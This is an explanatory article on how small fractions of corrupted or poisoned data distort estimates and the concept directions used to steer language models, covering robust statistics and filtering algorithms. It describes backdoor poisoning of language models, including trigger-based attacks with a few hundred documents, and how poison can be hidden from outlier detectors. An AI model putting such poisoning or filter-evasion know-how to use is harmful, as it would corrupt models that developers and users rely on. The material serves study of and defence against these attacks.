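# How small fractions of corrupted data distort the concepts a model learns

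## What are contaminated data and learned concepts?

A machine-learning model gets its abilities from examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Its developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and often on judgements about which of two answers is better. Some of the data is wrong at every stage. Web pages contain errors and spam, annotators press the wrong button, scripts that generate examples misfire, and now and then somebody plants material on purpose. Data contamination is the general name for this: part of the data does not come from the source its collectors intended. (Elsewhere in machine learning the same phrase means that test questions have leaked into the training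 set, which is a separate problem.)

Along with grammar and facts, a model trained this way learns something that works like a set of concepts. For instance, it handles harmful requests differently from harmless ones and refuses some of the harmful ones. Concepts such as harm, refusal and power-seeking matter for safety because much of a model's good conduct seems to depend on them. Published findings on how much bad data it takes to distort a concept look inconsistent. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) could still control a behaviour fairly well after corrupting 10 to 20 per cent of the examples that defined it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made models produce gibberish on cue with 250 documents among billions of words. Comparing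 these results requires some terms, first from statistics and then from the study of neural networks.

### Two models of contamination

Peter Huber, a pioneer of robust statistics, gave the standard description in 1964. Call the clean source P, the source of the bad data Q, and the contamination fraction ε (epsilon). In Huber contamination the data come from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

One can picture a weighted coin. For each example the coin comes up "clean" with probability 1 − ε, and the example comes from P; otherwise it comes from Q. With ε = 0.01 and 100,000 examples, about 1,000 are bad, and nobody knows which. Q can be anything at all. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses, it needs no resemblance to P and may put its examples arbitrarily far from everything else. So the model limits the quantity of bad data and leaves their badness open. (The smallest ε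 that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth is that estimate's breakdown point.)

In Huber's model, an imagined adversary picks Q. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that this adversary can only add data and must choose it without seeing the clean examples. The strong contamination model lifts both restrictions. After n examples are drawn from P, the adversary inspects them, removes up to εn of its choice, and replaces them with whatever it likes. For labeled data, computer scientists call the equivalent model "nasty noise".

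The power to delete data matters most when the relevant examples are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a fine-tuning set shows the model declining a certain kind of dangerous request. With ε = 0.01, a strong adversary can remove all of those examples, leaving nothing to learn the refusal from. A Huber adversary with the same ε can add examples of the opposite behaviour but cannot remove the refusals. Diakonikolas and Kane use a similar construction to show that, without some assumption about P, an adversary can erase all information about even a simple average.

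Which model fits real training depends on what an attacker can do to the data. Someone who posts pages on the web and hopes that a crawler collects them resembles Huber's adversary. A contractor who can edit a fine-tuning set is more like the strong adversary. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but say its feasibility has been studied less. Much contamination has no adversary at all. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) puts a curator's mistakes and deliberate poisoning under the same definition. The mathematics covers the worst case, so it also covers accidents, which usually do less damage.

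### What the bad data look like

Random noise has no pattern. Anderson and colleagues introduced it by replacing real examples with sentences generated character by character. With flipped labels, the examples are genuine but the labels are reversed, as when an annotator labels a harmful answer "harmless". Off-distribution data may be coherent but doesn't belong in the training set, such as text for another task or an outdated dataset.

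Deliberate poison can take any of these forms but differs in intent. Anderson and colleagues tested a form they call coordinated behaviour corruption, in which examples of one trait (seeking wealth) replace some of the examples of another (seeking power). Carelessly merging two files could produce the same mixture. The outcome depends on the coordination, because errors that follow a consistent pattern add up, while errors without a pattern tend to cancel in an average.

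Poisoned examples don't need wrong labels either. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. This happens with malware collections, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus software labels it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors for which the attacker also controls the labels.

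### What an attacker wants

NIST also classifies poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack makes the whole model worse. In early cases, attackers sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, and spam filters began to block legitimate mail as well. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because they lower standard accuracy figures. An attacker who simply flips labels may also have to corrupt a large percentage of the data to make the whole model worse.

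Other attacks change a model's output on a few chosen inputs, or on one group of inputs, without affecting its general performance. NIST notes that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a group is proportional to the group's size.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first ones in *BadNets*. Their street-sign classifier worked normally except when a stop sign carried a particular sticker, in which case it classified the sign as a speed limit. The backdoor could survive retraining for another task, and the sticker then still cut accuracy by 25 per cent on average. Standard tests can miss a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

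The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. This isn't enough by itself, because a model that showed the behaviour on every input would score 100 per cent. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more figures for a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. Clean accuracy is the percentage of inputs without the trigger that the model answers in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same percentage for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger. A precise backdoor scores high on all three measures.

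### Share and count

The contamination fraction is the share of training examples that are corrupted, and the poison count is the number of corrupted examples. The same attack can look small by one measure and large by the other.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the much smaller training set for their model with 600 million parameters, a share about twenty times larger.

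Anderson and colleagues used a much smaller dataset, with 800 pairs of examples per behaviour, so a contamination fraction of 10 per cent meant 80 corrupted pairs. That fraction is some 60,000 times larger than 0.00016 per cent, yet 80 is only about a third of 250. "A small amount of bad data" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean a small share or a small count. This ambiguity does not fully explain the disagreement between the two experiments, which also used their data quite differently.

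The local share of poison is the fraction of training examples of one particular kind that are poisoned. If a trigger phrase never occurs in the clean text, every training document that contains it is poisoned, so the local share for those documents is 100 per cent even when ε is 0.00016 per cent.

### Concepts as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. In a mid-sized language model the list may have 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which the activations vary with a concept. The idea grew out of work on word vectors, in which the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man".

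Finding such a direction requires examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, defined a concept such as "striped" by a set of striped images and a set of random ones. They trained a simple classifier to separate the model's activations for the two sets and took the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's direction. Because even a randomly chosen set of images yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random images and kept only concepts whose scores were consistent.

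The common recipe for language models is simpler still. Anderson and colleagues start from a list of prompts, each with one response that shows a trait and one that does not. They run every response through the model, record the activations at one fixed layer, average the two groups separately, and subtract. In symbols, if h(y) is the activation for a text y, the N texts y⁺ show the trait and the M texts y⁻ lack it, then

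v = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(yⱼ⁻).

This is the difference of means. It becomes a steering vector when multiplied by a strength α and added to the running model's activations. Typically, α = +1 brings out the trait and α = −1 suppresses it. The model's parameters do not change.

A single pair of texts differs in topic, length and phrasing as well as in the trait, and its difference vector reflects all of these. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of varied pairs to reduce this noise. But averaging does not remove anything that differs systematically between the two groups. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applied the recipe to 50 pairs of answers from models with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on harmful examples from one narrow domain. The paper cautions that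 the resulting direction may also encode differences in content or style. The method defines a concept only through its examples, so corrupting them changes the definition.

There is plenty of evidence that neural networks represent some concepts as directions, but each case holds only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. Networks do not represent every concept this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The survey also describes a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the definition of the concept mattered. Simple classifiers reading the network's activations could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when researchers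 tested for "my stone" against "your stone" instead, so the activations did contain the information, but under a different concept from the one researchers first looked for.

Steering can also fail when the data is clean, so a failure to steer doesn't prove that the data is bad. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 150 concepts on three small models. Difference-of-means vectors produced a coherent answer with the desired concept in only 16 to 22 per cent of attempts. Those attempts included steering strengths that were too weak or too strong, so the figure understates what careful tuning can do, but the range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts.

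### Three things that bad data can distort

The first is the direction that a researcher extracts. The model stays fixed, and only the researcher's examples are contaminated. Anderson and colleagues compare the corrupted vector w with the vector v from clean examples alone, using cosine similarity and projected length. Cosine similarity, (v·w)/(‖v‖‖w‖), measures the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Projected length, (v·w)/‖v‖, measures how far w reaches along v. For example, if v = (2, 0) and w = (1, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, and the projected length is 1, half of what it should be. Changing α can correct the length but not the angle. If w were (1, 0), the projected length would still be 1 but the angle would be correct, so doubling α would fix the error.

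This comparison uses the clean vector as a reference, though it isn't the only correct direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt, and the vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well.

Training on bad data can also change the model's internal representations, even if nobody extracts a direction from them. One way to measure this is to feed the model the same test inputs before and after training and compare the activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) did this with 100 held-out examples per task, at three layers, after every 400 training samples. Another way is to extract a concept direction again at each stage and measure how far it has turned. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction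 in three language models and found that it drifted in all of them, fastest at the start of training, even though the training data were unpoisoned logic problems and general dialogue. Since ordinary fine-tuning also changes representations, the fair comparison for a model trained on contaminated data is a model trained for as long on clean data, rather than the original model before training.

Researchers measure behaviour from a model's outputs. For backdoors, they use the attack success rate. For steering, Anderson and colleagues ask multiple-choice questions and record how strongly the model favours the answer that shows the trait over the one that does not. Other studies use a second model to label free-form answers.

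These measurements often do not change together. In the fine-tuning experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the internal drift went back and forth throughout training, regardless of whether the model's behavior was getting better or worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared two copies of one model, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical-advice copy's own misalignment direction from its activations made it misbehave less, but removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code copy made it misbehave more.

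## How far can a fraction of bad data move an estimate?

Researchers compute a steering vector from averages, so how well it resists bad data depends first on how an average responds to such data. Classical robust statistics deals with the simplest case, a single number. An example is one of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, recorded for many texts. A fraction ε of the recorded values is bad, the clean values scatter around some centre, and the task is to estimate that centre. Huber set up this problem in a 1964 paper, which Frank Hampel calls the founding paper of the field in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992).

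Suppose there are nine clean values: 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. Their mean is 5, and so is their median, the middle value in sorted order. If an attacker replaces the 8 with 8,000, the median stays at 5 but the mean jumps to 893, and larger replacements could raise it without limit. Replacing the lowest values with 8,000 instead moves the median more, but four replacements raise it only to 8, which is still a clean value. A fifth raises it to 8,000.

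Deleting outliers before averaging can fail because outliers can mask one another, as Loh (2025) warns in *Short course on robust statistics*. If the 7 and the 8 both become 8,000, the mean rises to about 1,781 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, to about 3,500. Both outliers now lie less than two standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that deletes everything beyond three standard deviations would keep them.

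### The breakdown point

Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a thesis of 1968. David Donoho and Huber published a version for finite samples in 1983, which is easier to picture and which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate. Let T be an estimator and x a sample of n values. Replace k of the values with anything at all and call the result x′. The breakdown point of T at x is

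(1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x) − T(x′)| = ∞},

where "sup" stands for the worst possible choice of replacements. For the mean, k = 1 is enough. Its breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which shrinks to 0 as the sample grows. The median breaks down at k = (n + 1)/2, rounded down, as Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, note. That is five values out of nine in the example, and the share approaches 1/2 in large samples. (Some statisticians, Loh among them, count the largest number of replacements an estimator withstands instead of the smallest number that breaks it. The two versions differ by a single data point.)

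No estimator of a centre can withstand corruption of half the sample, provided that adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. Suppose we move half the values in a sample up by a huge amount λ. We can view the result as the original sample with half its values corrupted, or as the original sample shifted up by λ with the other half corrupted. An estimator that withstood this much corruption would have to stay near both the original centre and that centre plus λ, which is impossible when λ is large.

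Without that proviso, the ceiling no longer applies. An estimator that returns 0 for every sample never breaks down. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, the statistician Xuming He (2005) gives a less trivial example, in which any estimator's result is cut off at −n and n, where n is the number of data points. The formula gives this estimator a breakdown point of 1, yet with 1,000 data points an attacker could still move the estimate to 1,000. Xuming He recommends keeping to the spirit of the definition, which is the smallest fraction of bad data that makes an estimate totally uninformative or unusable.

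Bad data can also make an estimate of spread collapse to zero. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven values in which 1.3 occurs five times. The median distance from the median, a common robust measure of spread, is 0.2 for this sample. Changing one other value to 1.3 reduces the measure to zero. An outlier filter that divided by this spread would then treat every value other than 1.3 as infinitely far out. So one bad value in eleven can break a robust measure if the clean data contain enough repeats.

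The breakdown point doesn't measure how large the error is at smaller fractions of bad data. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, but it can still be inaccurate when 30 per cent of the data is contaminated.

### The maximum bias

The maximum bias is the furthest that a given fraction of bad data can move an estimate when there is so much data that random variation has no effect. If a fraction ε of the values are bad and average q, and the clean values average 0, the overall mean is εq. Since q can be arbitrarily large, the maximum bias of the mean is infinite for every ε above zero.

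For the median, let the clean values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and write Φ(b) for the share of the curve that lies below b. To push the median up as far as possible, an adversary puts all the bad values above it. How far above makes no difference. Everything below the median is then clean, and the clean values below a point b make up (1 − ε)Φ(b) of the data. The median is the point where this share reaches one half:

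(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, turns a share back into a position on the curve. The table compares this maximum bias with how far the mean shifts when the bad values lie at each of two fixed distances from the centre. All figures are in standard deviations of the clean data.

| Contamination fraction | Median, worst case | Mean, bad values 1 away | Mean, bad values 10 away |
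|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.9 |

As the fraction of bad data rises, the median's error is small at first, then grows faster and becomes infinite at 50 per cent. The mean does much worse than the median when the bad values are far from the centre, but slightly better when they are close. At 10 per cent contamination, bad values less than 1.4 standard deviations from the centre move the mean less than they move the median. The median therefore mainly protects against bad data that looks extreme, since the mean is already fairly safe against bad data that resembles the clean data.

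The maximum bias is the worst case. Bad values that fall evenly on both sides of the centre would not move the median. The maximum bias also depends on the distribution assumed for the clean data, so the figures for the median, which assume a normal distribution, would change for another one.

### The influence function

Hampel's other measure concerns very small amounts of contamination. The influence function gives the effect on an estimate of adding a tiny share t of data at a single point x, divided by t:

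IF(x) = lim (T((1 − t)P + tΔₓ) − T(P)) / t as t → 0,

where P is the clean source and Δₓ is a source that produces nothing but the value x. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. The mean's influence function is x minus the true mean, so a point twice as far out has twice the pull. For the median of standard normal data, the function equals +1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below it. A value of 8,000 pulls no harder than a value of 1.

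Loh (2023) shows in *Robust statistics* that, for small ε, the maximum bias is roughly ε times the largest value of the influence function. For the median, that gives 1.25ε, or 0.0125 when ε is 1 per cent, which is almost exactly the figure in the table. A single curve of maximum bias against ε therefore shows all three measures. The largest influence is the curve's slope at zero, and the breakdown point is the value of ε at which the curve goes to infinity.

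The influence function alone does not show where that point is. Hampel (2005) writes in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that he had this problem in mind when he defined the breakdown point, because a straight-line approximation needed some indication of how far one could trust it. His rule of thumb is that the line is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half. This seems to overstate the line's accuracy a little for the median's bias. At 12.5 per cent contamination the line gives 0.157 and the true value is 0.180, while at 25 per cent it gives 0.313 and the true value is 0.431.

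People still use the mean because it makes better use of clean data. With clean normal data, the median needs about 57 per cent more examples to reach the same precision. Huber's 1964 paper offered a compromise, an estimator that treats values near the centre as the mean does and limits the pull of values beyond a cutoff k. The best cutoff, meaning the one that minimises the estimate's random variation in the worst case, depends on how much contamination one expects. If the bad data is symmetric around the centre, it is about 1.95 standard deviations for 1 per cent contamination and 1.4 for 5 per cent. Huber (1984) found in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that estimators of this type have a breakdown point of 1/2, like the median.

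### Why some error is unavoidable

No method can remove the median's remaining error, because the same data can arise from two different centres. Suppose two bell curves, centred at −b and +b, are each shrunk to an area of 1 − ε, and an outline follows whichever curve is higher. If b is such that the area under this outline is exactly 1, the outline is a possible distribution of the data. It can be split into the left-hand curve plus a fraction ε of bad data on the right, or the right-hand curve plus a fraction ε of bad data on the left.

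Nobody can tell from this source's data which centre is the true one, however much data there is, so any estimate will be at least b away from one of the two. By symmetry the area under the outline is 2(1 − ε)Φ(b), and setting this equal to 1 gives the same equation as for the median. Therefore, for normal data, no estimator can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than the median. At 10 per cent contamination, clean sources whose centres lie 0.28 standard deviations apart can produce identical data, and the safest guess is halfway between them.

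For small ε, the unavoidable error is roughly proportional to ε. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the constant of proportionality as √(π/2), or about 1.25. If the adversary can delete clean data as well as add bad data, the constant doubles to about 2.5.

Collecting more data does not remove the error that contamination causes. Loh proves that the error for normally distributed data is at least of order ε + √(log(1/δ)/n), where ε is the contaminated fraction, n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. Only the second term, which is sampling noise, shrinks as n grows. For the median, the two kinds of error are about equal when n = 1/ε², which is 10,000 examples at 1 per cent contamination and 100 at 10 per cent. Above that number, reducing contamination helps more than adding examples.

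When nearly 50 per cent of the data is corrupted, sampling noise becomes a problem again. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, a 2026 paper, shows that k corrupted examples reduce a sample's effective size from N to N − 2k, as if each one also cancelled a clean example. A sample of 1,000 with 450 corrupted examples would then have an effective size of 100.

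All this assumes that the clean data are normal, and normal data rarely contain extreme values. Suppose instead that we know only that their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is at most 1. For example, source A might always produce 0, while source B produces 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. B's variance is just under 1, and its mean is ε × 1/√ε = √ε. An adversary can make data from A look exactly like clean data from B by adding a fraction ε of values at 1/√ε. The two means differ by √ε, so every estimator must be wrong by at least √ε/2 in one of the two cases.

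At 1 per cent contamination, this unavoidable error is 0.05 standard deviations, four times the figure for normal data. The ratio grows as ε shrinks, reaching 40 at 0.01 per cent. Rare, extreme values are hard to handle because they may be a real part of the clean source, and an estimator should discard them only if they are corrupted.

The unavoidable error is smaller under stronger assumptions about extreme values. If the clean data have k bounded moments (limits on the average of the k-th power of the distance from the mean), the error is of order ε^(1−1/k), as both *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) and *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) show. This is √ε for k = 2 and approaches ε as k grows.

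Poisoned text made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data for the largest model of Souly and colleagues. At that fraction, even √ε comes to about a thousandth of a standard deviation. A shift that small in an overall average could hardly explain a working backdoor.

### Harm without breakdown

Breakdown in the strict sense means the error has no limit, but a safety-relevant concept can become useless or even dangerous long before that. Suppose a filter gives each request a harm score. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developers estimate the centre of the harmless scores with a median and block every request that scores more than 2 above it. With clean data, the filter misses 16 per cent of harmful requests. If 30 per cent of the supposedly harmless examples are corrupted in the worst possible way, which is still well short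 of the median's breakdown point, the threshold rises by 0.57 and the filter misses 33 per cent.

Some quantities cannot break down in the strict sense because they are bounded. The cosine similarity between a corrupted concept direction and a clean one, for instance, cannot fall below −1. Such quantities need another definition of failure, such as a negative similarity, where steering would push the wrong way. Xuming He similarly suggests that one could reasonably call a classifier broken once it does no better than random guessing.

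For most safety questions, the whole bias curve is therefore more useful than the breakdown point. Once someone decides how large a shift is acceptable, the curve gives the fraction of contamination that could cause it. If a system can tolerate a shift of at most 0.1 standard deviations, the median of normally distributed data is safe up to about 7 per cent contamination, or 4 per cent if an adversary can also delete clean examples.

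## Why is bad data harder to spot in many dimensions?

A median keeps the error small for a single number, but an activation in a mid-sized language model has 4,096 numbers. Taking the median of each one separately leaves a large total error, because the small errors in many coordinates add up. A bad example can also look normal in every coordinate while being far from the good data overall.

### An outlier at an ordinary distance

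Suppose each clean example has 4,096 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the centre is a sum of 4,096 squares that average 1 each, so its typical distance is √4,096 = 64. With so many terms, the sum varies little relative to its size, so more than 99 per cent of clean examples lie between 62 and 66 units from the centre, and none lie near it.

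Now an attacker adds 1 per cent of poison, all at the point whose coordinates all equal 1. This point is also 64 units from the centre, so its distance looks ordinary. Each coordinate looks ordinary too, since 1 is just one standard deviation out. But the poison raises every coordinate of the mean by 0.01, and across 4,096 coordinates these errors combine into a total error of 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. In general, poison hidden like this moves the mean by ε√d, where ε is the fraction of poison and d is the number of dimensions, so 10 per cent poison would move it by 6.4.

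The poison stands out in only one direction. Clean examples have variance 1 along every line, so along the line from the centre to the poison, almost all of them fall within 3 units of the centre. The poison is 64 units out, which raises the variance along this line from 1 to about 41.5 (0.99 from the clean data plus 0.0099 × 64² from the poison). Anyone who checked this line would notice the poison at once, but there are infinitely many lines to check.

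Identical copies would be easy to find by other means, so the attacker can scatter the poison a little. For example, poison centred 61 units out with a variance of 0.1 in each coordinate still lies at an ordinary distance and moves the mean by 0.61.

Poisoned points scattered in random directions at a distance of 64 may be impossible to tell from clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an algorithm doesn't need to find them, because their effects on the mean mostly cancel. A thousand such points among 100,000 would move the mean by only about 0.02. The algorithm only has to detect outliers that shift the mean in roughly the same direction.

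### Three kinds of median

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. At 1 per cent contamination, each of these medians can be off by 0.0127. In the example, all of them are off by that much, because every coordinate of the poison lies above the median. The total error is 0.0127 × 64 = 0.81, slightly worse than the plain mean. The same happens in one dimension when the bad values lie close to the centre.

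If the attacker had put the poison 64 units out along the first coordinate and at 0 in all others, only the first coordinate's median would have moved, and the error would have been 0.0127. But a random direction almost always involves nearly all the coordinates, so the attacker can get an error of order ε√d without choosing the direction carefully.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. Each example pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is, which limits the effect of extreme outliers. The clean examples surround the centre, so their pulls cancel there. If the estimate moves t units off-centre, they pull it back with an average force of only about t/64. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, they therefore move the estimate until 0.99 × t/64 = 0.01, or t ≈ 0.65. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean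 and Covariance* that the geometric median's error can grow with √d.

The Tukey median does not have this problem, because it takes every direction into account. Any flat surface through a point cuts the space in two. The point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any such cut leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the deepest point.

To see why the bound doesn't depend on d, suppose again that ε is 0.01 and that data is plentiful. Every cut through the true centre leaves half the clean data on each side, so the centre has a depth of at least 0.495, and the Tukey median must be at least as deep. If the median were t units from the centre, a cut through the median at right angles to the line between them would leave at most 0.99 × (1 − Φ(t)) + 0.01 of the data on the side away from the centre, even if all the poison were there. This share is at least 0.495 only if t is 0.025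 or less. The calculation doesn't involve d, so the bound is the same for 4 dimensions as for 4,096.

However, computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, and Lai and colleagues know of no algorithm for it whose running time grows only polynomially with the dimension, d. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method, with the same order of error, that combines one-dimensional medians from a finite set of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. For scale, 2 to the power of 4,096 has more than 1,200 digits. Faster approximations of the Tukey median exist, but they get worse as the dimension rises.

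Until 2016, then, the choice was between fast methods with an error of order ε√d and accurate methods that nobody could run.

### The filtering algorithm

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a way to search for the revealing direction efficiently. Their filter relies on the fact that poison cannot move the mean far in any direction without also raising the variance in that direction. For clean data that is normal with variance 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

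1. Discard any examples that lie absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining examples and find the direction in which they vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each example lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are far more examples than a bell curve allows, discard everything beyond it, and go back to step 2.

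Standard software can quickly find the direction of largest variance in step 2 without trying directions one by one. That direction is the leading eigenvector of the d × d matrix of the coordinates' variances and covariances.

In the example, step 2 finds the line through the poison, where the variance is 41.5. With the paper's constants, step 4 would put the cutoff about 5.6 units from the mean. All the poison lies beyond the cutoff, along with fewer than one in a million clean examples, so one pass is enough.

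The attacker could split the poison into ten groups, each 64 units out in a direction perpendicular to the others. Each group would raise the variance in its own direction to only about 5, and the filter might need ten passes. But the mean would move by 0.2 instead of 0.64, because perpendicular shifts add up to less than shifts in the same direction.

Step 4 sometimes removes clean examples too. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that no method can avoid this entirely, but the cutoff can ensure that the step removes more bad examples than good ones. Each pass therefore brings the data closer to the original clean set, and the process must end. A variant lowers the weights of suspicious examples instead of discarding them.

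### Why stopping certifies the answer

If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned and moves the mean by s in some direction, the poisoned points must lie, on average, s/ε units out in that direction. They add at least about ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, the increase is 0.64²/0.01, or about 41. So if the variance in every direction is at most 1 + λ, the poisoned points cannot have moved the mean by more than about √(ελ).

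So when the filter stops, the low variance is evidence that the mean is accurate. Any poison that remains in the data does little harm. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) gives the variance threshold in one published implementation as 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.14 for ε = 0.01. Poison 3 units out raises the variance to only 1.08, so the filter misses it, but it moves the mean by just 0.03. No added poison could move the mean by more than about 0.04 without raising the variance above the threshold.

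An adversary who can also delete clean examples can do slightly more damage. Deleting the highest 1 per cent of clean examples in some direction moves the mean by about 0.03. It also lowers the variance slightly, so poison can add more variance before it is noticed. The full guarantee by Diakonikolas and colleagues covers an adversary who inspects the data before adding and removing examples. They prove an error bound of order ε√log(1/ε), which does not depend on the number of dimensions.

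### Halving the space

Lai and colleagues independently found another efficient method in the same year. They also first limit the effect of distant points, by giving each example a weight that falls with its distance from the coordinate-wise median. They then examine the directions of largest variance, not just the top one, because an attacker can use decoys. Some of the poison could sit on both sides of the centre along one line, raising the variance there without moving the mean, while the rest moves the mean along another line. The top direction would then be unrelated to the shift. The filter instead discards the decoys and repeats its search.

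Lai and colleagues instead split the space into two halves, the d/2 directions with the most variance and the rest. The weighted mean is already accurate in the low-variance half. Suppose all the poison lies within 64 units of the centre. At 1 per cent contamination, it can add at most 0.01 × 64², or about 41, to the variance summed over all directions. If it added λ to the variance in some low-variance direction, it would have to add at least λ in each of the 2,048 high-variance directions too. So λ can be at most 41/2,048 = 0.02, and the mean in the low-variance half can be off by at most about √(0.01 × 0.02) = 0.014.

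The algorithm keeps this half of the answer and repeats the procedure on the other half. If it starts with 4,096 dimensions, one remains after 12 halvings, and there it takes the median. The errors from different rounds are perpendicular, so 12 equal errors combine to √12 times one of them. The total error is therefore of order ε√log d. For 4,096 dimensions, √log d is 2.9, while √d is 64.

For normally distributed data with known variance, the filter has the better guarantee because its logarithm depends on ε rather than d. The halving method has guarantees for a wider range of data, including any distribution with bounded fourth moments, but with a larger error. Lai and colleagues call it practical, and their program took at most a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 examples in 500 dimensions.

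### What the guarantees assume

Using the filter requires knowing the variance of the clean data. If the clean data naturally had a variance of 41 in some direction, the filter would wrongly flag that variation as poison. If the covariance matrix of the clean data is known, one can rescale the data so that the clean part has a variance of 1 in every direction. Estimating that matrix from contaminated data is possible but takes far more examples.

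If we know only an upper limit on the variance in any direction, the achievable error is of order √ε, as it is for a single number. Diakonikolas and Kane show that this error also does not depend on d.

The second requirement is enough data. For normal data with known covariance, the filter needs on the order of d/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 4,096, that is about 410,000 examples for ε = 0.1 and 41 million for ε = 0.01. Less contamination calls for more data because the guaranteed error is also smaller. Even without poison, the mean of n examples is off by about √(d/n), so reducing the error to ε takes about d/ε² examples.

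When the covariance matrix is unknown, the number of examples needed rises to about d²/ε², or 1.7 billion for d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1. The first version of the analysis needed d³/ε², or about 7 trillion, before a follow-up by the same team, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), lowered the figure. The follow-up also reported that many steps of the original algorithm were too cautious, and that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios.

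Few datasets of activations are close to this large. Anderson and colleagues, who used 800 training pairs per behaviour for steering, note that the requirement is hard to meet when d is 4,096. But a robust mean estimator can still be useful with fewer examples. With 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the mean of clean data is already off by about 2.3, while hidden poison making up 10 per cent of the data would move it by 6.4, so removing the poison would still eliminate most of the error.

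### Robust means with few examples

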